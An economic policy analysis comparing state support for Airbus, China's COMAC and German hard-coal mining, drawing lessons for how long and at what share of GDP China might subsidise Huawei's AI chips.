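The subsidy in such a loan is smaller than the loan unless the plane fails. Suppose a government lends $1 billion for ten years at 4%, when a private lender taking the same risk would want 10%. If the plane sells, Airbus repays $1.48 billion at the end of the ten years. A private lender would value that repayment at about $570 million when the loan is made, so the subsidy is about $430 million. If the plane fails, Airbus repays nothing and the subsidy is the whole $1 billion.

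Airbus made its first operating profit in 1990, twenty years after its founding, according to American Compass (2023). Airbus still borrows from public lenders. In June 2026 the European Investment Bank, which belongs to the EU's member states, lent it $3.4 billion.

### What the WTO found

In 2004 the United States withdrew from the 1992 agreement and filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO), which rules on trade disputes between governments. The EU filed its own complaint about American support for Boeing the same day.

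In 2011 the WTO's Appellate Body largely upheld the American case. USTR's *WTO Appellate Body Confirms Landmark Decision Against $18 Billion in European Subsidies* lists $15 billion of launch aid, spread across every model Airbus had made, and $3 billion of other help, such as new land for its Hamburg factory. USTR's *United States Prevails in Showing EU Subsidies to Airbus Continue to Break* (2018) quotes the original finding that "without the subsidies, Airbus would not have existed". Boeing also lost sales of more than 300 aircraft because of the subsidies.

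The $15 billion is the face value of the loans, so it overstates the subsidy. Airbus's *WTO EU/US Trade Dispute Concerning Alleged Subsidies* (2019) notes that the WTO treated the loans as subsidies only to the extent that their interest fell below market rates. The WTO also found that launch aid did not require Airbus to export or to use European parts. Either requirement would have made the aid a prohibited subsidy. Airbus could therefore accept the loans and still buy American engines.

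A second WTO ruling in 2018 found that aid for the A380 and the newer A350 was still causing Boeing to lose sales, but cleared the A320 and A330 programmes. The WTO also found that Boeing received $5–6 billion in improper American subsidies between 1989 and 2006.

After nearly fifteen years of litigation, the WTO authorised the United States to impose the largest trade penalties in WTO history, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing-Airbus Subsidy Dispute*. A 2021 truce suspended US and EU tariffs on about $11.5 billion of goods, and the two sides extended it in July 2026. Rogelberg (2026), in *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce*, reports that the new European Investment Bank loan has put the truce at risk. USTR complains that it still has no details of the loan. The interest rate would matter most, because a loan at market rates contains no subsidy.

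### Who gained from Airbus

The economists Damien Neven and Paul Seabright simulated the airliner market in 1995. Ten years later, Seabright wrote in *National and European Champions* that they had expected European governments to earn a comfortable return on their investment in Airbus. They expected most of that return to come from profits that Boeing would otherwise have made, and airlines and passengers to gain only modestly.

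Passengers gained little because a second producer also raises costs. Suppose airlines want 1,000 planes of a certain size, and average cost falls by 20% with each doubling of output. Two makers with 500 orders each would have average costs 25% higher than one maker with all 1,000, and the world would pay to develop two designs instead of one. Competition would push prices down, but the higher costs would limit the fall. Airbus also weakened the third big producer, McDonnell Douglas, which Boeing bought in 1997. Seabright doubted that American competition authorities would have allowed the takeover if Airbus had not existed.

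These results come from a model because reliable accounts for Airbus did not exist. The model predates the A380. If the results are right, Airbus passed the Mill-Bastable test for Europe, but the world as a whole either gained little or lost.

Chinese chipmakers could likewise gain by capturing some of Nvidia's large profits. Huawei can already do this in its protected home market, but it would need much better chips, and many more of them, to do the same abroad.

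Seabright also argued that a soft budget constraint, which usually leads to waste, can help an aircraft maker. Development costs are enormous and unit costs fall as output rises, so a new entrant has to convince customers and rivals that it will not give up. Customers' needs are also easy to describe. They want a plane that carries a given number of passengers a given distance safely, on as little fuel as possible.

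AI chips have the same high fixed costs and falling unit costs as airliners, but they improve much faster. Airbus first delivered the A320 in 1988 and still sells updated versions, so a company that took ten years to match it would still have had a market, whereas Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every year or two. Chip buyers also invest in software for a particular chip, which makes them harder to win over with a slightly lower price.

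Seabright found evidence that politicians are worse than private investors at ending projects, but not that they are worse at choosing them. Governments do sometimes withdraw support, though. Works in Progress describes a European short-haul jet that collapsed when it lost its state aid in 1977, because airlines preferred cheaper propeller planes.

### What COMAC cost

COMAC began in May 2008, when the state aerospace group AVIC, which also makes military aircraft, split off two Shanghai subsidiaries and the design of a small regional jet. The new company's investors included the central government, a Shanghai city fund, a steelmaker and an aluminium company. The best-known estimate of its support comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). CSIS's *China’s COMAC*, published in 2020, added up these amounts:

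| Part of the estimate | Billion yuan |
|---|---|
| Capital from the six founding shareholders | 19 |
| Reported financing from banks and other institutions by late 2016 | 253.5 |
| Bonds by late 2016, probably held by state bodies | 55.5 |
| Direct subsidies that COMAC reported | 0.5 |
| **Total ($49 billion)** | **328.5** |
| Further loans and bonds through 2020, if the average pace continued | 155 |
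| **Total through 2020 ($72 billion)** | **483.5** |

The higher total, $72 billion, is partly an extrapolation. Nearly all of it is credit, and COMAC may not have used much of it. Jamestown Foundation's *Comac's Homegrown Aircraft Goes Global* notes that the company's annual reports show losses of only $3 billion since its founding. CSIS contrasts its total with the $22 billion that Airbus received, but that compares loans Airbus drew with loans COMAC could have drawn.

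If COMAC had borrowed all 309 billion yuan of its loans and bonds at three percentage points below a private lender's rate, the subsidy would have been about 9 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) a year. Even if it had received all $72 billion and repaid nothing, the cost would have averaged about 0.06% of China's GDP a year, close to the extra cost of Huawei's best chips today. CSIS leaves out cheap land, tax relief and the cost to state airlines of buying COMAC's regional jet when they might have preferred a Brazilian or Canadian one. The first airline to buy that jet was half-owned by COMAC. Including these items could raise the total substantially, but probably not enough to make it hard for China to pay.

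### Many orders and few deliveries

The C919 is a single-aisle jet that competes with the Airbus A320 and Boeing 737. It first flew in 2017, and China's aviation regulator approved it in September 2022. CSIS had written less than two years earlier that approval was still a long way off. The C919 carried its first passengers on 28 May 2023.

COMAC has found it easier to win orders than to deliver planes. By 2020 it had announced 1,065 orders, of which CSIS could identify only 148 as firm. At the Zhuhai air show in December 2026 it announced 210 more, all from Chinese buyers, according to Gulf Times' *Chinese planemaker COMAC strikes domestic deals for 210 C919 jets* (2026). Two leasing companies, both subsidiaries of Chinese banks, ordered 150 of these, as 北京青年报's *国产大飞机C919获210架订单* (2026) reports. Leasing companies buy planes and rent them to airlines, so if the airlines later prefer Airbus,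 the banks will bear the loss.

COMAC has delivered 45 C919s in four years, 44 of them to China's three big state airlines. It had planned to build 150 a year by 2028. Airbus delivered 87 aircraft in November 2026 alone, according to *Airbus reports 23 commercial aircraft orders and 87 deliveries for Nov-2026* by the aviation research firm CAPA. COMAC's deliveries fell by 35% in 2026, according to CAPA's *What's behind COMAC's slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?*.

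The planes appear to work well. In the first nine months of 2026, C919s averaged 3.2 flights a day each, compared with 3.7 for A320s, according to industry data in Global Times' *C919’s average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320’s level* (2026). State airlines could fly a poor aircraft under political pressure, but they would struggle to fly an unreliable one that often.

COMAC's low output raises its costs. Airbus has delivered more than 12,000 planes of the A320 family, about eight doublings more than COMAC's 45. If costs fall 20% with each doubling, COMAC's would be about six times as high. But COMAC buys many of its parts from firms that have already made thousands of them. If bought parts are 60% of an A320's cost, COMAC pays the same for them as Airbus does, and the remaining 40% costs COMAC six times as much, the C919 is about three times as expensive to build. The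 real gap is probably smaller, since learning slows down in a mature programme and COMAC's engineers can copy known methods. Still, COMAC would lose the savings from its suppliers' experience if it replaced its foreign suppliers with Chinese ones that are just starting out.

### Engines that need an American licence

CSIS counted 82 main suppliers for the C919 in 2020. Only 14 were Chinese, and half of those were joint ventures with foreign firms. The LEAP-1C engine comes from CFM International, a joint venture between America's GE Aerospace and France's Safran. American companies supply much of the avionics, the electronics that help pilots fly and navigate.

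Washington can therefore halt the C919 without touching COMAC's factories. During a trade dispute in 2025, the Trump administration suspended exports of the LEAP-1C and other aircraft engine technology to China, then restored the licences, according to 于 (2026), in *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步*. After that, COMAC could no longer count on its supply. ch-aviation's *US caps aircraft parts exports to COMAC* reports that in October 2026 the US Commerce Department was limiting the number of parts it licensed for COMAC. A limit may suit Washington better than a ban, because American suppliers keep some sales and COMAC gets enough parts to keep working but not enough to grow quickly.

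CAPA links the fall in deliveries to these restrictions. It also notes that COMAC's programmes are still maturing, so American policy probably doesn't explain the whole decline.

China's alternative is the CJ-1000A, an engine that the state company AECC designed for planes of the C919's size. It has completed most of the tests the Chinese regulator requires, many of them on the ground or in chambers that simulate high altitude. People in the industry expect approval in 2027 or 2028. COMAC must then test the engine on the C919 and have the aircraft approved again, because a different engine changes the loads on the structure, the airflow over the wing and how the flight controls respond. Airlines are therefore unlikely to carry passengers with it before the end of the decade.

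The CJ-1000A's designers want it to burn 7% less fuel than the LEAP-1C, an ambitious target for a country's first large airliner engine. Its makers will learn how often it needs repair only after several years of airline service. Even a less efficient engine would be useful. A former chief engineer at China Southern's Zhuhai base told the South China Morning Post that the purpose was to guarantee supply and give airlines a choice, not to replace every imported engine. In 2020, CSIS warned that cutting COMAC off would push China towards this kind of self-reliance.

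### Why Airbus caught up

Airbus began with a market larger than any one European country could offer. COMAC has a huge market without needing a partnership, because the Chinese government controls the country's three largest airlines. CAPA thinks domestic demand could keep COMAC's factories going even if it sells little abroad. China's AI chipmakers are in a similar position, with more orders than they can fill.

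Airbus could also buy engines, the hardest part of an aircraft to make, from Boeing's suppliers. Among the main engine makers for both companies were two American firms, GE and Pratt & Whitney. They profited from every Airbus that used their engines, and Europe was an American ally, so Washington had little reason to cut Airbus off. Airbus could concentrate on the wings, cockpit and assembly, and compete with Boeing long before Europe could have made every part itself.

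COMAC can buy similar engines, but only while Washington permits it. China's chipmakers are worse off than COMAC, and much worse off than the display maker BOE was, because export controls keep them from buying the best machines and memory. For Huawei, the equivalent of buying American engines would be having TSMC make the chips it designs and buying Korean memory for them, which the controls exist to prevent.

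Works in Progress attributes Airbus's success mainly to its attention to customers, who could always choose Boeing. In the late 1970s the American carrier Eastern Air Lines borrowed four A300s for six months before it agreed to buy any. Even now, only about a third of Airbus's revenue comes from Europe, according to Rogelberg. Seabright contrasts Airbus with Concorde, the British-French supersonic airliner, whose engineers thought too little about passengers' comfort.

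COMAC's customers have less freedom, but they do have some. China Southern, which flies 13 C919s, has just chosen American-French engines for 63 new Airbus jets. Its pilots, mechanics and accountants can compare the two aircraft every day, and COMAC can learn from their criticism if its managers are willing to listen. European approval would bring in customers with no duty to buy Chinese. *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet* (Chen, 2026) reports that European pilots had almost finished testing the C919 in July 2026, but the date of approval was unclear. Beijing may be trying to speed up the process. NBR's *Delayed Airbus deliveries tied to Comac C919 approval* (2026) reports that China has delayed deliveries of Airbus planes because approval has been slow.

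Huawei's customers have the least choice. DeepSeek could return to Nvidia when its training on Ascend chips failed, but if Beijing keeps Nvidia's chips out, the next lab with the same problem will have to keep trying on Ascend. Huawei will then get more help finding its faults, but lose less if it is slow to fix them.

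## German hard coal: sixty years of support without hope of catching up

The governments behind Airbus and COMAC hoped to build an industry that could survive without state support. Germany supported its hard-coal mines from a sales crisis in 1958 until the last one closed in December 2018, even though for most of that time nobody could seriously expect them to recover. Hard coal is the black coal that power stations burn and steelmakers turn into coke. Germany's lies deep underground, while many foreign producers dig theirs from open pits at a fraction of the cost.

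### The crisis of 1958

Coal fuelled West Germany's postwar reconstruction, and the government kept its price low to speed recovery. In 1956 the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, made the government stop controlling the price. Imports of cheap oil and coal then rose sharply. Furnaro, Herpich and colleagues (2021) report in *German Just Transition* that output fell from 150 million tonnes in 1957 to 112 million in 1967, and the workforce from 600,000 to 287,000.

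Unemployment in the mining regions hardly rose at first, because steel and metal firms were hiring. The government paid for early retirement and retraining, partly with a tax on imported oil. From 1963 mining companies also received premiums for closing capacity. In 1968 twenty-five of them merged into Ruhrkohle, later renamed RAG.

*Western Europe's Long Retreat from Coal and Implications for Energy Trade* (Steenblik and Mateo, 2020) describes how other governments also subsidised coal while letting the industry shrink slowly enough to avoid mass unemployment. The oil shocks of the 1970s gave the industry a reprieve until oil prices slumped in 1986. Even after those shocks, imported coal cost much less than German coal.

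### Contracts, a levy and grants

Suppose a tonne of German coal costs €150 to mine and a tonne of foreign coal sells for €50. No power station or steelworks would choose to buy German coal at €150, so Ruhrkohle signed purchase contracts with both industries and public money covered the difference. The steelmakers' contract, which ran from the 1960s to 1998, guaranteed them all the coke and coking coal they needed at the import price. Aid under this contract grew from €89 million in 1967 to more than €2 billion in 1989.

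From 1974, electricity customers funded the support for coal used in power stations through a surcharge known as the Kohlepfennig, or coal penny. Electricity suppliers owed the levy to a federal office, but the law let them pass all of it on to their customers, according to a teaching case from Universität des Saarlandes. A household in Hamburg therefore helped to pay for mines in the Ruhr through its electricity bill, and the cost stayed out of the federal budget.

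The Federal Constitutional Court struck down the levy in October 1994. It reasoned that electricity customers, meaning practically everybody, had no special responsibility for the mines, and that if a secure energy supply benefited the whole country, the government had to pay for it out of taxes. From 1998 the aid came directly from the federal budget, with contributions from the mining states. Total support peaked in 1996 and then fell every year until 2005. The court's ruling probably contributed to this decline, since coal aid now competed openly with other spending while the government was also paying for reunification.

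### What it cost

The best-known figures come from *Eine Streitschrift zu den Argumentationslinien des Gesamtverbandes des deutschen Steinkohlenbergbaus* (Frondel, Kambeck and Schmidt, 2006), a polemic against the coal industry's association by economists at RWI, a research institute in Essen, in the Ruhr. It puts support at about €375 million a year in 1959–1968, nearly €5.5 billion a year in 1989–1998, and €6.7 billion at the 1996 peak. Support was about 0.2% of GDP in the 1960s and 0.35% in 1996. The 1996 share was about five times the share of China's GDP that goes to the extra cost of Huawei's best chips today.

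Estimates of total support range from €128 billion to more than €330 billion, mostly because they measure different things. Frondel and colleagues reach €128 billion by adding up federal and state aid and the electricity levy from 1958 to 2005, without adjusting for inflation. Oei (2020) counts at least €330 billion by including indirect subsidies, which can cover tax breaks, loan guarantees and exemptions from environmental charges.

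Estimates of federal support differ even for a single year. *Steinkohlesubventionen* (2017), by the German parliament's research service, lists €1.05 billion in federal grants budgeted for 2017. The Kiel Institute for the World Economy counted €2.6 billion of federal support for the same year, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Study offers critical look at German government energy subsidies*. The research service's figures leave out tax breaks, the states' contributions and some payments to former miners. Its grants from 2006 to 2017, the years after the RWI total ends, add up to another €16 billion.

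Frondel, Kambeck and Schmidt (December 2006) calculated in a second paper that support rose from about €16,000 per employee in 1980 to €60,000 in 2005, even as the industry shrank. The 2005 figure was well above a miner's average pay because it also covered other costs of running the mines. The government could therefore have saved money by paying every miner a full salary to stay at home.

### Why support lasted

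Closures would have hit a few places very hard. The mines of the Ruhr, in the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, produced up to 123 million tonnes a year, and those of the Saarland up to 16 million. Politicians feared what would happen to the miners and their towns, and they had close ties to the unions and mining companies, according to Climate Policy's *Lessons from six decades of hard coal production phase-out in Germany* (2020). These ties also made it hard for new industries to set up in the Ruhr. The Saarland did more to encourage them and attracted a Ford car plant.

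Federal money gave North Rhine-Westphalia a strong reason to keep its mines open. In 2005 the state contributed €494 million and the federal government nearly €1.8 billion, so each euro from the state came with about €3.60 of federal money. Frondel and colleagues object that the state's residents pay federal taxes too. Counting those taxes, they estimate that residents bore almost 39% of the cost instead of 22%. But people elsewhere still paid about 61%, so the subsidy could appeal to the state's politicians even if it left the country as a whole worse off.

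By then mining employed about 36,000 people, or one in every 200 workers in North Rhine-Westphalia, which could hardly explain so much support. The coal association argued that 100,000 jobs depended on mining and that each euro of aid generated €1.60 of economic activity. Frondel and colleagues answered that digging up a good road and filling it in again would also create orders for other firms. The industry also advertised heavily, although contracts already guaranteed its sales. The federal auditors objected because the advertising could do little except protect the subsidy.

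The association's other main argument was that domestic coal would still be available if imports failed. But coal keeps well, so a country can stockpile it. On the figures in the example above, a subsidy of €2.5 billion would have bought about 50 million tonnes of foreign coal, nearly twice what German mines produced in 2004 and about nine months of national consumption. There were also many exporters, most of them friendly. When the EU banned Russian coal in 2022, Germany replaced its largest supplier within months, although prices were very high for a time.

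China has a better case for paying to secure its supply of AI chips than Germany had for coal. Coal burns just as well after ten years in storage, but chips lose value as better ones appear, and China's stockpile of foreign memory is running out.

### Mining less each year

In a young industry, costs usually fall as output grows, but mining gets harder as the easiest seams run out. Output per German miner rose from about 250 tonnes in 1957 to roughly 700 in 2004, partly because companies closed weaker pits. But the best overseas mines produced up to 16,000 tonnes per worker, and new exporters kept the world price low. From the early 1990s, imported coal cost about a third as much as German coal cost to mine.

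The yearly subsidy therefore depended on whether output fell faster than the gap between cost and price per tonne grew. Until 1996 the gap grew faster, so the subsidy rose. After that, output fell faster in most years. Support was a little over €100 per tonne in 2004. By 2018 a tonne cost about €250 to mine and sold for about €80, a gap of about €170.

| Case | Output (million tonnes) | Gap per tonne | Yearly bill | Share of GDP |
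|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 26 | €100 | €2.6bn | 0.12% |
| 2018 gap, 2015 output | 6.2 | €170 | €1.1bn | 0.03% |
| 2018 gap, if output had stayed at the 2004 level | 26 | €170 | €4.4bn | 0.13% |
| 2018 gap, if output had stayed at the 1957 level | 150 | €170 | €25.5bn | 0.76% |

The last case is extreme, since Germany was using only 66 million tonnes of hard coal a year by 2004, but it shows how much the closures saved. The gap per tonne grew by about 70% after 2004, yet the bill fell by more than half.

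Germany could cut coal output without harming customers, because power stations and steelworks could buy cheaper foreign coal instead. Similarly, American shippers can often use trucks or rail instead of American-built ships. China's AI companies have no such substitute while export controls and Beijing's own rules keep out Nvidia's best chips. If China limited the subsidy by making fewer AI chips, these companies would have less computing power.

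### How the support ended

At the end of 2006, support looked unlikely to end soon. Frondel and colleagues warned of "museum mining" that might go on forever, and *Hard Coal Subsidies*, an article in the journal *Energy Policy*, predicted that support would continue well into the next decade and possibly beyond. Yet on 7 February 2007 the federal government, the two mining states, RAG and the miners' union agreed to end subsidised mining by the end of 2018.

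By then imports were plentiful, and the workforce had fallen by more than nine-tenths since 1957. RAG's plans to list on the stock market also drew attention to the unpaid costs of old mines, such as pumping out water. The settlement created the RAG Foundation to cover these costs, drawing partly on the group's investments outside mining.

Bernd Tönjes, who ran RAG's mining company, told parliament that the 2018 end date rested on modelling of the earliest date that would be "sozialverträglich", or socially acceptable (Tönjes (2007), *Steinkohlefinanzierungsgesetz*). In practice this meant giving miners time to retire early or find other work. The law capped federal spending for 2009–2019 at €12.4 billion, with North Rhine-Westphalia's contributions on top, and required parliament to reconsider the decision in 2012.

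Germany had already chosen 2018 as its closure date when the EU adopted the same deadline in 2010, as the British think tank ODI notes. EU limits on state aid to companies are nevertheless often given as a reason for the closure. EU governments settled on 2018 after the European Commission had proposed ending the aid in 2014, even though the Commission's own impact assessment had assumed 2020, according to the German think tank cep.

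The EU made the German promise much harder to break. Under its 2010 decision, a government could cover a mine's operating losses only if the mine had a plan to close permanently by 31 December 2018. Schmidt, Frondel and Kambeck (2011) explained in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Steinkohlefinanzierungsgesetzes* that parliament's promised review was incompatible with that condition, and parliament deleted the review in July 2011. Coal prices were high again at the time, so a review in 2012 would have been a good opportunity for the industry to ask for more support. Schmidt and colleagues thought that German coal was far from competitive even at those prices.

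The last mine closed on 21 December 2018. Furnaro and colleagues report that no coal worker became unemployed directly, because all of them retired early or moved to other jobs. Unemployment in the Ruhr as a whole, however, reached 15.1% in 1987 and 16.4% in 2005, and averaged around 11% in the 2010s. The decline of steel caused some of this, but *Lessons from Germany’s hard coal mining phase-out* concludes that an earlier exit would have cost much less and made room for new industries.

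Costs continued after mining ended. Federal and state governments had set aside about €1 billion for 2019, partly because they paid the aid a year in arrears. Official data from D-EITI, which publishes figures on Germany's extractive industries, list federal adjustment payments up to 2024. The RAG Foundation must also keep managing the water in the old mines, a task German law treats as perpetual.

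## What decides how long support lasts

Of the eight older industries, counting two each in shipbuilding and airliners, three have lost their support and five still get help. Germany ended its coal subsidies on a date that the government, the mining company and the miners' union had agreed eleven years earlier. East Germany's chip programme ended when the state did. Brazil's computer reserve ended when its legal term was running out and industrial users had turned against it.

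| Industry | Years of support | Highest yearly burden (share of GDP) | Cost against the leaders, early | Cost against the leaders, late | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East German chips | 1977–1990 | 1–2% | About 2 times (64-kilobit chip) | About 15 times (256-kilobit chip) | The state, and customers in the Soviet bloc |
| Brazilian small computers | 1977–1992 | 0.1% | 87% higher (1984) | 27% higher (1988) | Computer buyers |
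| Chinese display panels | 2003 to now | Probably under 0.1% | Unknown, about three years behind | Low enough to drive out rivals | Cities, state banks, small shareholders |
| Chinese merchant ships | 2006 to now | Just under 1% | Unknown | Low enough to win most new orders | Central and local government, state banks |
| American merchant ships | 1920 to now | 0.003% today | Up to about 2 times (before 1981) | 4 to 5 times | Shippers, and taxpayers until 1981 |
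| Airbus | 1970 to now | Probably under 0.1% | Unknown | Level with Boeing | Governments, as lenders |
| COMAC | 2008 to now | About 0.06% | Unknown | Perhaps 3 times | State banks, state shareholders, airlines |
| German hard coal | 1958–2018 | 0.35% | Aid of about €3 a tonne (1960s) | About 3 times | Electricity customers, then taxpayers |

| Industry | Foreign tools and parts | Export sales | Result | What ended support |
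|---|---|---|---|---|
| East German chips | Smuggled or home-made | Mostly the Soviet bloc | Costs rose further above the leaders' | Collapse of the state |
| Brazilian small computers | Licensed designs, restricted imports | Almost none | Three to five years behind | Users' opposition and a legal end date |
| Chinese display panels | Bought freely | Worldwide, inside televisions and phones | World leader | Continues, now for OLED |
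| Chinese merchant ships | No embargo | Over 90% of output | World leader, at a poor return | Continues at a lower level |
| American merchant ships | No embargo | None for decades | At most five large ships a year | Continues, with a waiver in 2026 |
| Airbus | American engines | About two-thirds of revenue | Overtook Boeing | Cheap public loans continue |
| COMAC | Western engines, under American licence | Almost none for the C919 | 45 C919s delivered | Continues |
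| German hard coal | No embargo | Sold mainly at home | Closed | An agreed date, backed by EU law |

Some of the entries are rough estimates. Nobody has added up the yearly cost of China's panel makers, but the 42 billion yuan that Hefei and Wuhan offered for BOE's two largest plants would have been only 0.05% of China's GDP for one year. The United States put support for Airbus at $18 billion over more than three decades, or about half a billion dollars a year shared among several large economies. Brazil's price gaps come from the lower of two estimates.

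### The size of the bill

Higher costs do not consistently lead governments to end support sooner. They did at the extremes, where East Germany carried the heaviest burden for 13 years, while the Jones Act, which costs the least, is 106 years old. Between those extremes, German coal support cost more than three times as large a share of GDP as Brazil's computer programme and lasted four times as long.

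Brazil and Germany both moved to end support after its cost had fallen. Brazilian buyers' losses were down to a fifth of their peak two years before President Collor began to dismantle the reserve. Germany chose its closing date for coal when aid was about a third of its 1996 share of GDP. Who could see the cost mattered more than how large it was. German coal aid fell steadily once it had to compete with other spending in the federal budget.

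There may still be a ceiling on spending. China's shipbuilding support came close to 1% of GDP for three years and then dropped sharply. East Germany was still spending at least that share in 1989, but it was close to bankruptcy. Two cases can't establish a limit, but in none of the eight did a state spend several percent of GDP on one industry for a decade.

### How fast the leaders improve

The two longest-lived programmes protected products that hardly change. A power station can burn German coal as easily as foreign coal, and an American tanker can stay in service for decades. East Germany and Brazil protected electronics, and neither programme lasted more than fifteen years. Each new generation of chips needed new factories, so the state had to pay again every few years to keep its position.

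BOE doesn't fit this explanation, because it caught up in electronics after two decades of support. Like Airbus and China's shipyards, the other two leaders in the second table, it had open access to foreign tools or parts and large sales abroad. East Germany and Brazil had neither advantage, and American shipyards had only the access. Access to tools and foreign customers therefore explains success better than the speed of the technology does.

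Rapid improvement in the best chips affects how long support lasts mainly by harming those who have to use domestic ones. A carmaker with five-year-old computers falls a little further behind its foreign competitors each year, whereas a steelmaker loses nothing by burning domestic coal if it is sold at the import price.

### Users who can complain

Users helped to end support only in Brazil, where exporters had to buy the domestic product and had political influence. Elsewhere, most users could buy from another supplier or paid the world price.

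East Germany's machinery makers had a good argument and the chief planner's support, but chip users also need someone who has to listen to them.

Like Brazil's carmakers, China's AI companies compete with foreign firms that have better equipment. They can't vote against the policy, but they are among the country's most important companies, and Beijing can placate them. Some provinces already cut their power bills, and the government can let in some foreign chips when the shortage becomes too severe. BNN Bloomberg (2026) reported in March that Chinese authorities had approved Nvidia's H200, although it was unclear when the chips would be allowed into the country. Exceptions like this would prolong support by removing the angriest users' reason to fight it.

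### The security motive

At least five of the eight programmes had a security argument behind them, and those have lasted from 13 to 106 years, so a security motive alone is a poor guide to how long support will last. It makes failure harder to prove, because an industry kept for emergencies can lose money every year without anyone calling it a mistake. The Jones Act has so far survived even an emergency in which the government turned to foreign ships.

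The security argument for subsidies weakens when a country can get the same security more cheaply, as Germany could have done by stockpiling coal. China has no such alternative for AI chips. The closest precedent is East Germany, where planners facing a similar embargo never proposed closing their chip industry, even when they thought the country was nearly insolvent.

Germany and Brazil also both set an end date in law. Supporters of a subsidy that expires have to win a new vote to keep it, whereas opponents of one with no end date have to win a vote to stop it. The Jones Act's opponents have been failing to do that for decades.

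### What the famous cases leave out

These eight programmes are famous partly because they lasted long enough for people to write about them. If a government starts ten programmes every year, and nine close after three years while one runs for sixty, the average programme lasts 8.7 years. But in any given year, 27 short programmes and 60 long ones will be operating, and their average lifetime is 42 years. Historians see a similar sample, so famous cases make support look more durable than it usually is.

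Successful ventures also get more attention, and BOE is far better known than the ventures that failed. With only eight industries and at least four possible explanations, a reader could make almost any theory fit.

The bias towards long-lived programmes matters less for China's chip support than for a new programme, but the bias towards winners still applies in full. The Big Fund dates from 2014, so China's support has already outlasted the kind of scheme that ends unnoticed after three years.

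### China's bill at different prices

The size of the bill may set only a loose limit on support, but the simplest estimate puts China's extra cost in 2026 at 0.1% of GDP. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips that year. At $20,000 each, they would cost $30 billion, or about $34,000 per H100-equivalent. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips at $40,000 each come to $236 billion, or about $10,300 per H100-equivalent. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents would have cost $9 billion at Nvidia's price, so the extra cost is $21 billion, compared with a 2026 GDP that FocusEconomics puts at $20.2 trillion.

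The $20,000 price is a weak estimate of the average because Epoch AI assumed it for the Ascend 950DT, which makes up only about a fifth of Huawei's output. The September prices that Reuters reported are a better guide, and TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026) also relays a price of more than 110,000 yuan for the older 910C. At those prices, and at the exchange rate of about 6.7 yuan to the dollar used in China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), the year's output would sell for $28 billion, or an average of $18,600 a chip. That is close to $20,000 only because a few very expensive chips offset many cheap ones.

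September prices reflect a shortage. At the start of the year the 950PR was about a quarter cheaper and the 910C sold for about 90,000 yuan. In July Huawei quoted as little as two-thirds of the September price for a 950DT. Huawei's own forecast of its 2026 AI chip revenue, which Wu reported in the Financial Times, was much lower, at about $12 billion. Huawei may have made that forecast before prices rose, and it earns no sales revenue on chips it keeps for its own data centres.

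| Prices used for Huawei's chips | Cost of 2026 output | Cost per H100-equivalent | Extra cost in 2026 | Share of GDP | Extra cost of matching Nvidia's 2026 output | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's revenue forecast | $12bn | $13,600 | $3bn | 0.01% | $80bn | 0.4% |
| Prices earlier in 2026 | $20bn | $23,200 | $11bn | 0.06% | $300bn | 1.5% |
| September 2026 prices | $28bn | $31,700 | $19bn | 0.09% | $490bn | 2.4% |
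| $20,000 for every chip | $30bn | $34,100 | $21bn | 0.10% | $550bn | 2.7% |

Nvidia's price is uncertain too. NVIDIA (2026) reported data-centre revenue of $89.0 billion for the quarter that ended in July, and the company reported $107.6 billion for the next. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) gives a company forecast of about $130 billion in total revenue for the quarter after that. Estimating the first quarter from Nvidia's growth rate gives roughly $390 billion of data-centre revenue for the fiscal year, or $17,100 per H100-equivalent. This figure includes networking equipment and complete racks, which Huawei's card prices leave out, so it makes Huawei's cards look cheaper relative to Nvidia's. Even so, using it lowers the burden at September prices only from 0.09% to 0.06% of GDP.

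To match Nvidia, China would need 23 million H100-equivalents a year. At $20,000 a chip, they would cost about $780 billion, or nearly 4% of GDP, which is what IMF economists estimate China spends on all its industrial policy. Buying the same computing power from Nvidia would cost $236 billion, so the extra cost is the $550 billion in the table. The extra cost is somewhat higher for 4-bit arithmetic, where Nvidia's new chips are strongest.

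These totals assume that Huawei's unit costs would stay the same at 26 times the output, but they would fall. If they fell by 20% with each doubling of output, September's cost of $31,700 per H100-equivalent would drop to about $11,100, close to what Nvidia charges now. But Nvidia will improve too. If its price fell by 30% a year for four years, it would reach about $2,500, and the extra cost of 23 million H100-equivalents would be around $200 billion, or 1% of GDP. By then, 23 million would be less than a quarter of Nvidia's yearly output.

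### What the sum leaves out

The burden formula requires the cost of making a Huawei chip, but only prices are public, so the burden figures in the table include Huawei's profit.

Nvidia sells the B200 for $30,000 to $40,000, about five times its estimated manufacturing cost. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that each chip costs Nvidia about $2,900 in memory, $1,100 in packaging, $1,000 in chips lost to faulty packaging and $900 in processor dies, with the rest going on power supply and assembly. The estimate excludes research, software and networking. If the same ratio holds for Nvidia's other chips, an H100-equivalent that sells for $10,300 costs about $2,000 to make.

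Because Nvidia's margin is so high, Huawei could spend five times as much on manufacturing and still charge the same price. The actual gap in their costs may be very large. At the grey-market price that one Shenzhen broker quoted, the memory in a 950DT would cost about $16,000, more than five times what Nvidia pays for twice the capacity. Nvidia's margin makes China's subsidy look small relative to the difference in cost, but that margin could shrink. If Nvidia halved its prices, the extra cost of Huawei's 2026 output would rise by about $5 billion and the cost of matching Nvidia by nearly $120 billion.

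The sum also excludes state investment in factories. If the Big Fund spent all $47.5 billion of its third phase on AI chips over five years, that would add about $9.5 billion a year, or 0.05% of GDP. This is an upper limit for the fund, because it invests across the whole chip industry and chip prices already cover some of the cost of factories.

Electricity adds less to the cost, around $0.8 billion a year for Huawei's 2026 chips. Running 26 times as many chips would cost about $20 billion a year and draw some 39 gigawatts, more than many countries use.

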